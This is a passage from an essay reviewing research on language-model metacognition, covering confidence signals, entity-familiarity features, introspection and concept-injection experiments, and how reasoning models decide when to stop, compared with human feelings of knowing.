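Yax and colleagues attribute the contrast to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. In medicine, they trained the models on some topics, such as surgery, and tested them on others, such as ophthalmology. In arithmetic, they trained the models on harder multiplications and on adding and subtracting one-digit numbers, then tested them on multiplying by a one-digit number. When the models trained on arithmetic judged science or medical questions, their confidence also followed output consistency. Across individual questions, the less a question resembled those in training, the closer confidence was to output consistency.

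The two abilities also emerged at different times. Confidence began to follow output consistency early in training. Later it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on new topics in science and medicine. The models seem to have learned how well they do on particular kinds of question, much as a teacher learns that a pupil is weak at fractions. Yax and colleagues call this third-person metacognition, and they call the use of output consistency first-person because the model draws on a property of its own state.

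A predictor trained on accuracy might learn to track consistency instead, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model puts 97 per cent on one option in each of 100 questions. That option is right in 80 of them, and in the other 20 the right option gets 1 per cent. The model's average accuracy is (80 × 0.97 + 20 × 0.01) / 100 ≈ 0.78. A predictor that can detect how strong the preference is, but not whether it is right, does best to predict 0.78 every time. It will be 0.19 too low on the 80 questions and 0.77 too high on the other 20. To do better, it would need information about which 20 are wrong, which the strength of the preference doesn't provide. Koriat's students had a similar problem with misleading questions.

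A model computes its answer probabilities from its activity at the end of the network, so the predictor might have read output consistency from there. To check this, the researchers repeated the training with the predictor halfway through the network. The correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but on science and medicine, confidence still followed output consistency more closely than accuracy. On arithmetic, where confidence had followed accuracy more closely, the difference nearly disappeared. Information about consistency is therefore available well before the model computes its answer probabilities.

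It is less certain that this information is first-person. If most models answer certain questions consistently, a network could estimate consistency from the wording alone, without using its own preferences. Yax and colleagues report no comparison with a predictor given only the wording. They also used small models, compressed to fit on a single graphics processor, and factual questions with fixed options. Larger models that write their own answers may assess themselves differently.

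People may rely on consistency too. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw reflected their consistency more closely than their accuracy. Consistency in that study meant the chance of giving the same answer again, so the result is similar but not identical to the one for language models.

### Signals for known and unknown names

Other researchers have looked for the cues inside models that had not been trained to assess themselves. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many signals, only a few of which are active at once. They had two of Google's Gemma 2 models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown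 if it got them all wrong.

One signal in the middle of the network was active mostly for known names, and another mostly for unknown ones, across all four categories. "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated the first, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the second. Titles of songs released after the models' training also tended to activate the unknown-name signal.

These signals resemble people's sense that a question is familiar, because they arise at the name, whatever is asked about it. But Ferrando and colleagues sorted the names by whether the model could recall facts about them, and a model can usually recall the most facts about the names that appear most often in its training text. The signals could therefore reflect familiarity, stored facts or both. An experiment closer to Reder's would train a model on text that repeats a name without giving any facts about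 it, and then check whether the known-name signal becomes active.

Artificially strengthening the signals, a method called steering, shows what they do. Strengthening the unknown-name signal made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name signal made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it otherwise declined to answer questions about. Altering the model so that no part of it could produce the unknown-name signal greatly reduced refusals.

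The researchers had found the signals in a version of the model that had only been pretrained, but they steered the post-trained version. Post-training thus seems to have taught the model to base refusals on a signal it already had. Anthropic's 2025 study of the circuits in one of its Claude models described a related mechanism in which the model declines to answer by default unless signals for a known name override the refusal.

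Steering also changed recall. Later parts of the network fetch facts by attending to the name, and strengthening the unknown-name signal reduced this attention, even for names the model knew. This is a little like how an unfamiliar question discourages people from searching their memory. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, strengthening either signal moved its answer in the expected direction, though only slightly for unknown names.

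The same team found a separate signal at the end of a question, just before the answer. Among questions the model attempted, this signal distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an area under the curve of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responds to statements that something is unknown, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

### Whether models rely on these signals

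Steering shows that a signal can change an answer, but not that it normally does. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether Gemma uses the name signals at the strengths they reach without steering.

They first reproduced the original result. Steering with the unknown-name signal raised the share of questions that the model declined from 33 to 79 per cent. When they then set the signal near the top of its ordinary range, at the last token of the name only, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When they set it higher than they had seen on any ordinary question, the share rose by 12 points.

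Che and Li also paired questions about known names with matching questions about unknown ones. Gemma declined the questions about unknown names 28 percentage points more often, and Meta's Llama 3.1 declined them 45 points more often. In one test, Che and Li copied the strength of a signal from the unknown name to the known one to see how much of this gap it would reproduce. In the other, they copied it from the known name to the unknown one to see how much of the gap would disappear. They tested the two published signals and a broader one for each model, the difference between its average activity on known names and on unknown names.

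| Signal | Share of the gap that copying in reproduced | Share of the gap that removal eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, published unknown-name signal | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, published known-name signal | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, broad signal | 27% | 61% |
| Llama, broad signal | 89% | 7% |

No effect of the published signals was clearly different from zero. The broad signals had larger effects. In Llama, copying in the broad signal was almost enough to make the model decline, but removing it had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the broad signal had a much larger effect than copying it in. Models therefore seem to use information about whether a name is known, but the published signals carry little of it.

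Che and Li also asked about the same thing under a common name and a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Common names strengthened the known-name signal and raised accuracy by 11 points. Copying the signal's strength from the common name to the rare one didn't raise accuracy, but copying all of the activity at that point recovered nearly the whole gain. The known-name signal is therefore a sign that the model can answer, but it contributes little to the answer itself.

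An accurate internal signal can even make a model more likely to give the wrong output. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a signal that separated invented names from real ones perfectly. Its direct effect on the output was to make words such as "fictional" less likely and "The", a typical opening for a made-up answer, more likely. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the network contained the information needed for monitoring, but this signal didn't produce the right control.

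### Whether models can report their own activity

A model can use cues to assess itself accurately without inspecting its own states. Other experiments look directly for such inspection, usually called introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for a test of introspection in the strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning that nobody could pass the test using the prompt alone. The second is that the report must come from a state that represents something about another of the model's states, for instance that an answer came from guessing. They acknowledge a weaker sense, in which people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they apply to others, and say that models could more easily introspect in this sense.

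In 2025 Ji-An and colleagues gave a model sentences with labels calculated from the model's own activity. In one version, a simple classifier used this activity to sort the sentences into two groups. After seeing some labelled examples, the model predicted the labels of new sentences better than chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that models can monitor their activity.

Singh and colleagues object that the labels also reflected the sentences' content. Many of the sentences described either a harmless act or a wrong one, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her, so a model could learn to sort them by content. When they shuffled the labels before training the classifier, so that the classifier's groups no longer matched the content, the models did little better than they would have by always guessing the more common label. In another version of the test, classifiers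 that saw only the input, before the network had processed it, predicted the labels as well as the models did.

The second result is more damaging because it shows that the test never required privileged access. The first result might instead arise because models can access activity that is meaningful to them but not arbitrary patterns of activity, just as people can report feeling sure but not the firing of a random set of their neurons.

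A 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues has a similar weakness. The researchers gave models evidence that contradicted what they had learned, for example that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris. They measured from each model's activity which belief was stronger, and asked the model to predict the result. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that were given only two names, such as France and Rome, and these predicted the result as well as the models did, or better. Singh's team suspects that the classifiers relied on simple properties such as how common a name is, in which case familiarity would again be the cue.

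Two studies that Singh and colleagues discuss have better controls. Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than other models with the same information could. This suggests privileged access, but a model could make these predictions by working out what it would answer, without representing any of its own states. Plunkett and colleagues trained models in 2025 to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves rather than monitoring their choices as they made them.

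### Noticing an injected concept

The best-known experiment avoids the problem of privileged access. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025), of Anthropic, recorded the pattern of activity that represents a concept and added it to a Claude model's activity. He told the model that a researcher might inject a thought on some trials, and asked whether it noticed one. Nothing in the prompt indicates whether a thought was injected, so a model that answers correctly must be using its internal activity.

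According to *Introspection or entropy?*, a critique on an internet forum, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and point in the network. They rarely reported an injection when there was none. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. In a later paper, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang, Lindsey and colleagues found moderate rates of detection and no false reports over a range of prompts. Detection worked best when the model was playing the assistant character that post-training gives it, which suggests that post-training brings the ability out.

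Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open-source models. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably name the injected concept, and their wrong guesses were often common, concrete words such as "apple". The feeling of error in people is often just as unspecific. Training can improve identification in at least one small model. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters learned to report injected concepts and correctly named "volcano", which had not appeared in its training.

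Singh and colleagues accept that this test requires privileged access, but doubt that the models detect the injections themselves. An injection also makes the model's state unusual, and in Lindsey's design the two always occur together. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open-weight models that had passed the original test, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, often called this an injection too. When they were also given the option of answering that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models because they didn't have access to them.

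These results make it likely that the open-weight models respond to anything odd, but they are weaker evidence that the models don't monitor themselves at all. A woman told to think about the sea all day might reasonably say that somebody put the thought into her head. Singh and colleagues grant that a system could represent the content of its states correctly without knowing where they came from. People can also mistake the source of a feeling.

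Even perfect detection wouldn't meet the second condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the total size of its activity exceeds a threshold. It would catch injections reliably, but it wouldn't represent its own states any more than a fuse does when it blows. To distinguish such a rule from real self-monitoring, researchers would have to find the mechanism inside the network and show that it is separate from the one that does the task. Singh and colleagues regard Macar and colleagues' work as a first step.

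A model could also detect injections reliably and still be bad at judging its own answers. An injection pushes the network into an unusual state, whereas a confident mistake may leave nothing unusual to detect. Yax and colleagues point out that models learn from text containing errors, so a false belief can be as firm as a true one and produce the same internal signal. If so, the model could not find the mistake by inspecting its internal state and would need outside information, such as a record of how often it has been wrong on similar questions.

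## How reasoning models decide when to stop

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. A chain can include several attempts at the problem, checks of earlier steps and changes of approach. If a model's estimate of its own accuracy affected its behavior, the chain should end when the answer is probably right and continue when it probably isn't.

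A reasoning model usually ends its own chain of thought by producing a special token that separates the reasoning from the answer. This token has some probability at every step, and training determines when that probability is high. Suppose the token had a 5 per cent chance of appearing at the end of each paragraph, whatever the paragraph contained. Chains would average 20 paragraphs, and their length would be unrelated to whether the answer was right. To do better, a model must have learned to make the token more likely when it has a good answer.

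Developers can also set a token budget, which cuts the reasoning off at a fixed length. Researchers sometimes use a budget to lengthen the reasoning, with software that adds a word such as "Wait" when the model is about to stop early, so that it continues. Finally, a separate program can monitor the reasoning and end it. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, sort such methods by when they make the decision. Before the reasoning starts, routing decides whether the model should reason at all, and a fixed budget sets the limit. Early exit decides during the reasoning.

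### Long chains for easy questions

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked models to add 2 and 3. Reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens as ordinary ones. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, solved the sum 13 times, counting objects and converting the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals. Its first solution was correct and took 39 of the response's 901 tokens. On three sets of maths problems, the first solution was correct in more than 92 per cent of the responses that contained a correct answer.

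The models wrote more for harder problems but produced more solutions per problem for easier ones. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the easiest competition problems and 3.9 on the hardest.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on simple questions, such as how many centimetres are in a one-metre rod, and on hard puzzles and competition maths. Some of the models can answer with or without a chain of reasoning.

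| Model | Easy questions right, without and with reasoning | Reasoning tokens per easy question | Hard questions right, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9%, 98.1% | 1,588 | 14.0%, 47.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9%, 98.3% | 1,632 | 18.9%, 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4%, 99.3% | 706 | 32.1%, 58.3% |

The contrast comes partly from how the researchers chose the questions. They kept an easy question only if another model answered it correctly in all eight attempts, and they kept a type of puzzle only if a small reasoning model beat a much larger non-reasoning one by more than ten points. Overthinking also varies a lot between models. On the easy questions, OpenAI's o3 used 235 reasoning tokens on average, while one of Mistral's models used 3,303.

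Guan and colleagues measured how much the later part of a reasoning chain adds. They cut chains from six open-weight models at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. On average, 64.3 per cent of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy had first peaked, and accuracy at the end of the chain was 9.03 points below the peak.

The second figure probably exaggerates the harm, because the peak is chosen in hindsight. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of being right at each of 32 cuts, about as many as an average chain would have. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut will score about 75 per cent by luck alone, so accuracy will seem to drop by 25 points even though the model's chance of being right stayed the same. The peak can also fall early by luck, which makes the rest of the chain look useless. A safer conclusion is that late reasoning seldom helps, since most later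 steps left accuracy unchanged.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites one explanation, that errors accumulate with each step. It also cites a related finding that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable.

### Good ideas dropped too early

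A reasoning model can write a long chain of thought without following any idea far enough. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, studied reasoning models on hard maths and science problems. Wrong responses used 225 per cent more tokens than right ones and changed approach 418 per cent more often. In one response, QwQ-32B-Preview went through 25 lines of thought. The first could have led to the answer, but the model dropped it after 411 tokens, wrote about 7,270 more and ended with a guess.

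Wang and colleagues call this underthinking. They had two other models judge whether each abandoned line of reasoning could have led to the right answer, and found at least one such line in over 70 per cent of the wrong responses. That share is weaker evidence than it seems, because in their own check the method wrongly approved about 18 per cent of the lines that led to a wrong answer. If a response contained five hopeless lines and the method judged each independently, it would approve at least one of them 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.82⁵ ≈ 0.63).

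Their intervention is better evidence. When they lowered the probability of words that begin a new approach, such as "alternatively", QwQ-32B-Preview became more accurate on the hard problems without further training. Some of the switching must therefore have kept it from reaching right answers.

A shorter token budget would have prevented the 13 solutions to 2 + 3, but it wouldn't make a model stay with its first idea on a hard problem. Choosing any length in advance also has limits, because the best place to stop depends on how a particular attempt is going. When Guan and colleagues had the same model reason about the same question several times, the share of tokens after the peak differed between two chains by 20 percentage points on average.

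### Reading correctness from internal activity

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether a model's internal activity shows how an attempt is going. They split chains of reasoning wherever a word such as "wait" or "double-check" signalled a new attempt, and had another model grade each attempt's answer. They trained a small predictor, called a probe, to estimate from the activity at the end of an attempt whether its answer was right.

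Across six reasoning models and four sets of maths and logic problems, the probes' area under the curve was mostly above 0.7, and it passed 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths. Calibration error was 0.10 or less in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set. The probes did poorly on problems unlike those they were trained on. One trained on school maths scored 0.82 on similar problems but only 0.56, close to chance, on logic puzzles.

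The activity also contained some information about whether the answer would be right before the model had written it. A probe predicted this with about 65 per cent accuracy a tenth of the way through an attempt and 79 per cent at the end. But a probe that always predicted "right" would have done nearly as well, because about 77 per cent of the answers in that model's training data were right. The area of 0.84 for the same model and problems is better evidence that the probe could tell right answers from wrong ones.

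Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to end the chains of an 8-billion-parameter model on competition maths, stopping each chain at the first answer whose estimated chance of being right passed a set threshold. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the model used 19 per cent fewer tokens and its accuracy stayed at 88.6 per cent. With a threshold of 85 per cent, it used 24 per cent fewer tokens and its accuracy fell to 88.2 per cent, a loss of about two problems in 500. Stopping every chain after the same number of attempts gave about 82.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.4 per cent for the probe with a threshold of 80 per cent, which used a similar number of tokens.

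The researchers conclude that reasoning models encode whether they are right but don't use this information efficiently. The experiment shows that about a fifth of the tokens were unnecessary on these problems. It is less clear that the model could have detected this, because the probe learned from answers that someone had marked right or wrong. As with the signals for known names, a researcher may be able to read information from a network even if that information has little influence on what the network does.

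### Ratings that don't control reasoning

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 problems involving text, code or images. Before solving each problem, the model rated from 0 to 1 how strongly it felt that it knew the answer, under instructions not to calculate anything. Afterward, it rated how sure it was of its answer.

Cao and colleagues call the first rating a feeling of knowing and the second a judgment of learning, terms they take from Nelson and Narens. But psychologists use "judgment of learning" for a prediction, made while studying, that one will remember something later, and would call the second rating retrospective confidence.

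Both ratings were generally higher for problems that the models got right. The later rating usually predicted correctness better, with an area under the curve between 0.66 and 0.87 across the nine models. Most models were badly calibrated, however. OpenAI's GPT-OSS had the best discrimination, but the calibration error of its later rating was 0.41. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 met all the researchers' standards for discrimination and calibration.

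The length of the reasoning had no consistent relation to the ratings. Claude models often wrote less when they gave a high rating, while several open-weight models wrote more. Cao and colleagues interpret this as monitoring without control, although the Claude models' pattern could be a sign of some control. Writing most when least confident is also not necessarily a good use of effort. For example, a student near the end of an exam does better to skip a hopeless question and work on one she has nearly solved.

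The researchers then built a controller for Sonnet 4.6, training a simple classifier on the 100 problems to decide from the two ratings whether to accept an answer. If the classifier rejected it, the model tried again, up to four attempts in all. On each new attempt it was given its earlier answers, ratings and reasons for doubt, but not its earlier reasoning, which might have led it into the same mistake. If there were several attempts, a separate judge read them in random order, without the ratings, and chose one.

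For example, the model had to name the present-day Vietnamese province where the Ming general Mu Sheng suffered his first major defeat. It rated its confidence at 0.18 and gave four different provinces in four attempts. The judge correctly chose the second, Nam Dinh.

Cao and colleagues tested the controller on 1,859 new problems from three benchmarks, covering expert-level questions, programming, and reasoning about images. They compared it with other ways of using extra computation on the same model.

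| Method | Answers right | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Model criticises and revises its answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Model has to keep reasoning when it tries to finish | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, a scoring model picks one | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, a language model reads them all and answers | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
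| Controller that uses the ratings | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The controller was the most accurate method and cost a little over half as much as always making four attempts. Self-criticism was the cheapest way to improve, at about 4 cents per point gained, compared with about 6 cents for the controller. These costs are rough, since the paper lists self-criticism as cheaper than a single attempt on the expert-level questions, even though it averaged 1.7 attempts.

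The controller helped most when the first answer had a low rating, raising accuracy from 16 to 42 per cent. When the first rating was high, accuracy fell from 67 to 64 per cent.

Extra attempts can help even without ratings to guide them, so Cao and colleagues compared the controller with random retries, though on only 100 problems. One attempt got 44.0 per cent right, random retries 45.7 per cent, and the controller, with the same average number of attempts, 47.0 per cent. The controller's margin of error runs from 37 to 57 per cent, so this result doesn't establish that the ratings improved accuracy. Cao and colleagues have better evidence that the ratings picked out answers worth keeping. When the controller stopped after one attempt, its answer was right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.6 per cent when the stopping was random.

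The ratings were much less useful for choosing between attempts at the same problem. They varied more than five times as much between problems as between attempts at one problem, and always choosing the highest-rated of four attempts got 44.0 per cent right, no better than a single attempt. The ratings may therefore have mostly reflected how hard each problem was, which a model could judge from the wording. The full test covered only Sonnet 4.6, the model with the best ratings, so the controller might help the other models less.

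### Fitting effort to difficulty

Developers can also try to train a model to stop at the right time. Chen and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview solve each training problem ten times, threw out the wrong responses, and trained the model to prefer short correct responses to long ones. They also cut redundant solutions from the preferred responses but kept some double-checking. The resulting model used 48.6 per cent fewer tokens on a set of 500 competition problems without losing accuracy.

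Such training teaches a model to be brief on problems it can already solve, but may not teach it when a harder problem needs more work. Aggarwal and colleagues tried several remedies, including rewards for shorter reasoning, programs that route each question to a suitable mode, and prompts. Many improved results on easy questions but worsened them on hard ones, or the reverse.

Many developers leave part of the decision to the user. Some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, let the user turn reasoning on or off, and others offer levels of effort. Higher effort tends to produce longer chains, but how much this helps depends on the task. Cao and colleagues cite leaderboard scores for a programming benchmark on which OpenAI's o4-mini got 80.2 per cent at high effort and 74.2 per cent at medium. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found no significant change from higher effort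 on two tests of reasoning about what other people think.

Someone who chooses one effort level for a whole set of tasks still relies on the model to divide its effort among them. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including several of the newest, on 125 interactive visual puzzles. People solved 94.1 per cent of the puzzles, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1 per cent. The stronger models didn't reason more than the weaker ones overall, but they spent more of their reasoning on the hard puzzles, which suggests that models are getting better at matching effort to difficulty. But when the open-weight models misread a puzzle early on, their later reasoning rarely corrected the mistake and tended to include invented evidence for it.

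### Whether models have a standard for stopping

People working on a puzzle seem to answer when their confidence reaches a threshold that falls over time. Zhang and colleagues' probe and Cao and colleagues' controller instead use a fixed threshold, with a limit on how long the model can continue. The probe requires the same estimate for the tenth attempt as for the first, and the controller applies the same rule to every answer until it runs out of attempts.

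A reasoning model that ends its own chain of thought has no explicit threshold for stopping. Training may have produced something like one, if the model becomes more likely to output the end marker as some internal sign of a good answer gets stronger. Wrong answers tend to come after longer chains, as people's less confident answers come after longer work, but this could happen without any threshold if hard problems lead to both longer chains and more errors.

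Researchers could test whether a reasoning model stops at a fixed or falling threshold by recording a probe's estimate when each chain of reasoning ends. Similar estimates for short and long chains would suggest a fixed threshold, while lower estimates for long chains would suggest a falling one. Zhang and colleagues found that the model often kept reasoning after the estimate had passed 90 per cent, which is already evidence against the idea that it simply stops when the probe's estimate reaches a threshold.

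A fixed confidence threshold can also act like a falling one if confidence becomes inflated. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) proposes that models assess whether their reasoning so far is sufficient. It cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, especially when wrong, and become more so the longer they reason. Suppose a model stops at 80 per cent confidence, and every 1,000 tokens of reasoning add 4 points of unwarranted confidence. After 5,000 tokens, it would accept an answer with only a 60 per cent chance of being right. People may have the same problem, since extra information can raise their confidence even when it is irrelevant.

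People can also lower their own standard, for instance when they are bored or the question doesn't matter much. For a reasoning model, other people make most of these decisions. Developers choose what training rewards and how large the token budget is, and users may choose the level of effort. If training rewards right answers and doesn't penalize token use, the model loses no reward by solving 2 + 3 thirteen times, which probably explains some of the overthinking. A penalty would discourage this, but if it were too large, the model would learn to give up on problems it could have solved with more work.

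## Whether an unfelt signal can do the work of a feeling

A quiz contestant's feeling of knowing responds to cues such as a familiar question, arises without anyone asking for it, and makes her press the buzzer. She can have the same kind of feeling about an arithmetic problem, and she can tell a teammate how sure she is. If a language model's confidence plays an analogous role, it should have these five features too. Researchers can test for each one without settling whether the model feels anything.

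| What an epistemic feeling does | Does a model's signal do it? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks success through indirect cues | Yes | Strong |
| Arises unasked | Yes, in the models tested | Fairly strong, from a few open-weight models |
| Changes what happens next | Partly | Moderate |
| Serves many kinds of task | Mostly not | Moderate, and people may fall short too |
| Is available to other processes and agents | Yes inside the network, poorly outside it | Fairly strong for the inside, weak for the outside |

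### Signals that arise unasked

Models meet the first condition. Their confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance, and it seems to depend on cues such as the familiarity of a name or a strong preference for one answer. Like the feeling of knowing, it also fails when those cues mislead.

The second condition is harder to test, because a researcher who asks for a rating may be causing the model to work one out. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by examining the model's activity before the request. They showed Google's Gemma 3 trivia questions with the answers it had given earlier, and then asked how confident it was. A model processes text in order, so its activity at the line break straight after the answer can't depend on a request that comes later. Shifting that activity towards the pattern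 typical of high confidence raised the model's rating, and shifting it the other way lowered the rating. The same change one token later had no effect.

They also copied the activity at the line break from one question to another. Activity from a question the model had been sure about made it more confident in an unrelated answer, and activity from one it had been unsure about made it less confident. When they stopped the model from looking back at the question and answer as it gave its rating, the output changed in only about 10 per cent of cases, no more than in a control condition, so the model was evidently not working out its confidence afresh.

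The main result held for a small Qwen model, a reasoning model, and questions on maths and general knowledge. After the researchers scrambled the answer, restoring the activity at the line break only partly restored the rating, so other parts of the network probably contribute. The findings are still good evidence that the signal forms before anyone asks for it. If Arango-Muñoz is right that epistemic feelings arise only when thinking goes unusually well or badly, the signal differs from them in that it seems to follow every answer. That would make it more like the monitoring that produces a feeling than like the feeling itself.

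The signal is also more than the probability of the words in the answer. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10 per cent of the variation in the model's ratings, while its activity after the answer explained 38 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But the answer's probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did, with an area under the curve of 0.75 against 0.71.

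### Whether the signal affects behaviour

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,000 four-option questions, and it answered 63.7 per cent correctly. They then repeated the questions with an added option to abstain and a false warning that some might have no correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent. The more confident it had been in the first round, the less likely it was to abstain, and its confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's general difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 per cent.

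GPT-4o used its confidence, but not very efficiently. In the first round, its confidence had an area under the curve of 0.90. If that figure held for all these questions, at least 81 per cent of the 434 answers it was most confident about must have been right. When GPT-4o chose which 434 questions to answer, it got 69.1 per cent right. The warning may have made it suspicious of questions it could answer.

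The researchers then altered Gemma's activity to see whether confidence causes the choice. Gemma abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions when they pushed it hardest towards low confidence and on 7.0 per cent when they pushed it hardest towards high confidence. But they derived the pattern for high confidence by comparing questions on which Gemma much preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which it hardly did, so the pattern could include a preference for answering as well as confidence. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of the abstention option, so it comes close to measuring abstention itself.

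The link between confidence and behaviour also depends on the model and the wording. The researchers left Llama 3.1 out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions. In a later test, they told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given level. The prompt they used for GPT-4o barely worked on Gemma, so they tried 20 paraphrases and kept the most effective. Cao and colleagues also found no consistent relation between models' ratings and how long they reasoned. Confidence changes what some models do next, but less dependably than a feeling of rightness changes whether a person thinks again.

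### Whether one signal serves many tasks

People can feel sure of a sum, a date or a translation, but in models, what a researcher learns about confidence on one task often doesn't carry over to another. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes predictors trained on one set of questions to recognise right answers from models' internal activity. On three other sets, their average area under the curve ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance. On a fourth set they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, although a predictor trained on that set scored 0.99.

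Sometimes a signal carries over from one task to another but not in the other direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested predictors of a model's verdict on its own answers. A predictor trained on a task about whether one sentence follows from another scored 0.934 on trivia, nearly as well as one trained on trivia (0.986). A predictor trained on trivia scored only 0.587 on the sentence task, against 0.868 for one trained on that task. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no representation of confidence that worked across factual recall, logic and mathematics. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* found that even the cues in models' written reasoning about their confidence did not carry over between maths and recall, though they did between two sets of maths problems.

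These failures don't rule out a common signal, because a predictor can rely on features specific to the questions it was trained on. In *The Confidence Manifold*, training a predictor on several sets of questions together improved its transfer to two other sets by 23 to 42 percentage points in three of the models, so the models may have a signal common to different tasks that is hard to isolate. Liu and colleagues knew of no study that had directly tested whether a single mechanism produces a model's various judgments about itself.

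The condition may also be too strict, because people's metacognition may not be one general ability either. But nearly all of people's epistemic feelings are pleasant or unpleasant to some degree, which may give them the common scale that Proust proposes. Nobody has shown that models have such a scale.

### Whether others can use it

The signal is available to later steps in the network. The signal that forms after an answer is carried forward to the point where the model gives its rating, and first-round confidence predicts whether a model will abstain. People who read the model's output have less access to the signal. Liu and colleagues report that even leading models mostly fail to match their wording to their internal uncertainty, although training helps, as do prompts that tell a model it has good metacognition.

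Models may also make little use of one another's stated confidence. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) tested what makes a model follow the text it is given. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" in the text altered the behaviour of a Qwen model by only about 0.01, although the model did respond to cues such as the credibility of the source. This result comes from one model on one task, but two models that ignored each other's stated confidence could not improve their decisions by sharing it, the way Bahrami's pairs of people did.

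### Three positions

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. On this view, a signal that did everything a feeling of rightness does would be a feeling of rightness, whatever it was made of. Current models match the feeling only in part, both in behaviour and in range of tasks, which is a problem for anyone who says they already have such feelings. A functionalist can reply that the role comes in degrees and that models have a simpler relative of the human state, but must also explain why the same reasoning doesn't give feelings to any device that monitors itself, such as a thermostat.

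The philosopher Daria Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects to what she calls the lightweight account of introspection, which she attributes to François Kammerer and Keith Frankish and to Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan. On that account, a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. The account is deliberately neutral about whether the system feels anything. Zakharova argues that it counts every sort of self-regulation as introspection, even in systems that clearly don't introspect. Singh and colleagues suggest that one might draw the line between programs that only use the values in their memory, as ordinary programs do, and programs that can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A model that declines to answer because its confidence is low may only be using the confidence value.

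Others grant that models have signals that play the role of epistemic feelings but deny that these signals are felt. Their best evidence is that people correct some slips, such as typing errors, without noticing them. But people usually feel something when they spend minutes trying to recall a name, so the human evidence doesn't show that the whole role can be filled without feeling. Those who hold this view also need a reason to think that models' signals are like the ones that correct typing errors and not like the ones involved in searching for a name, because the fact that a signal can work without being felt isn't evidence that it is unfelt.

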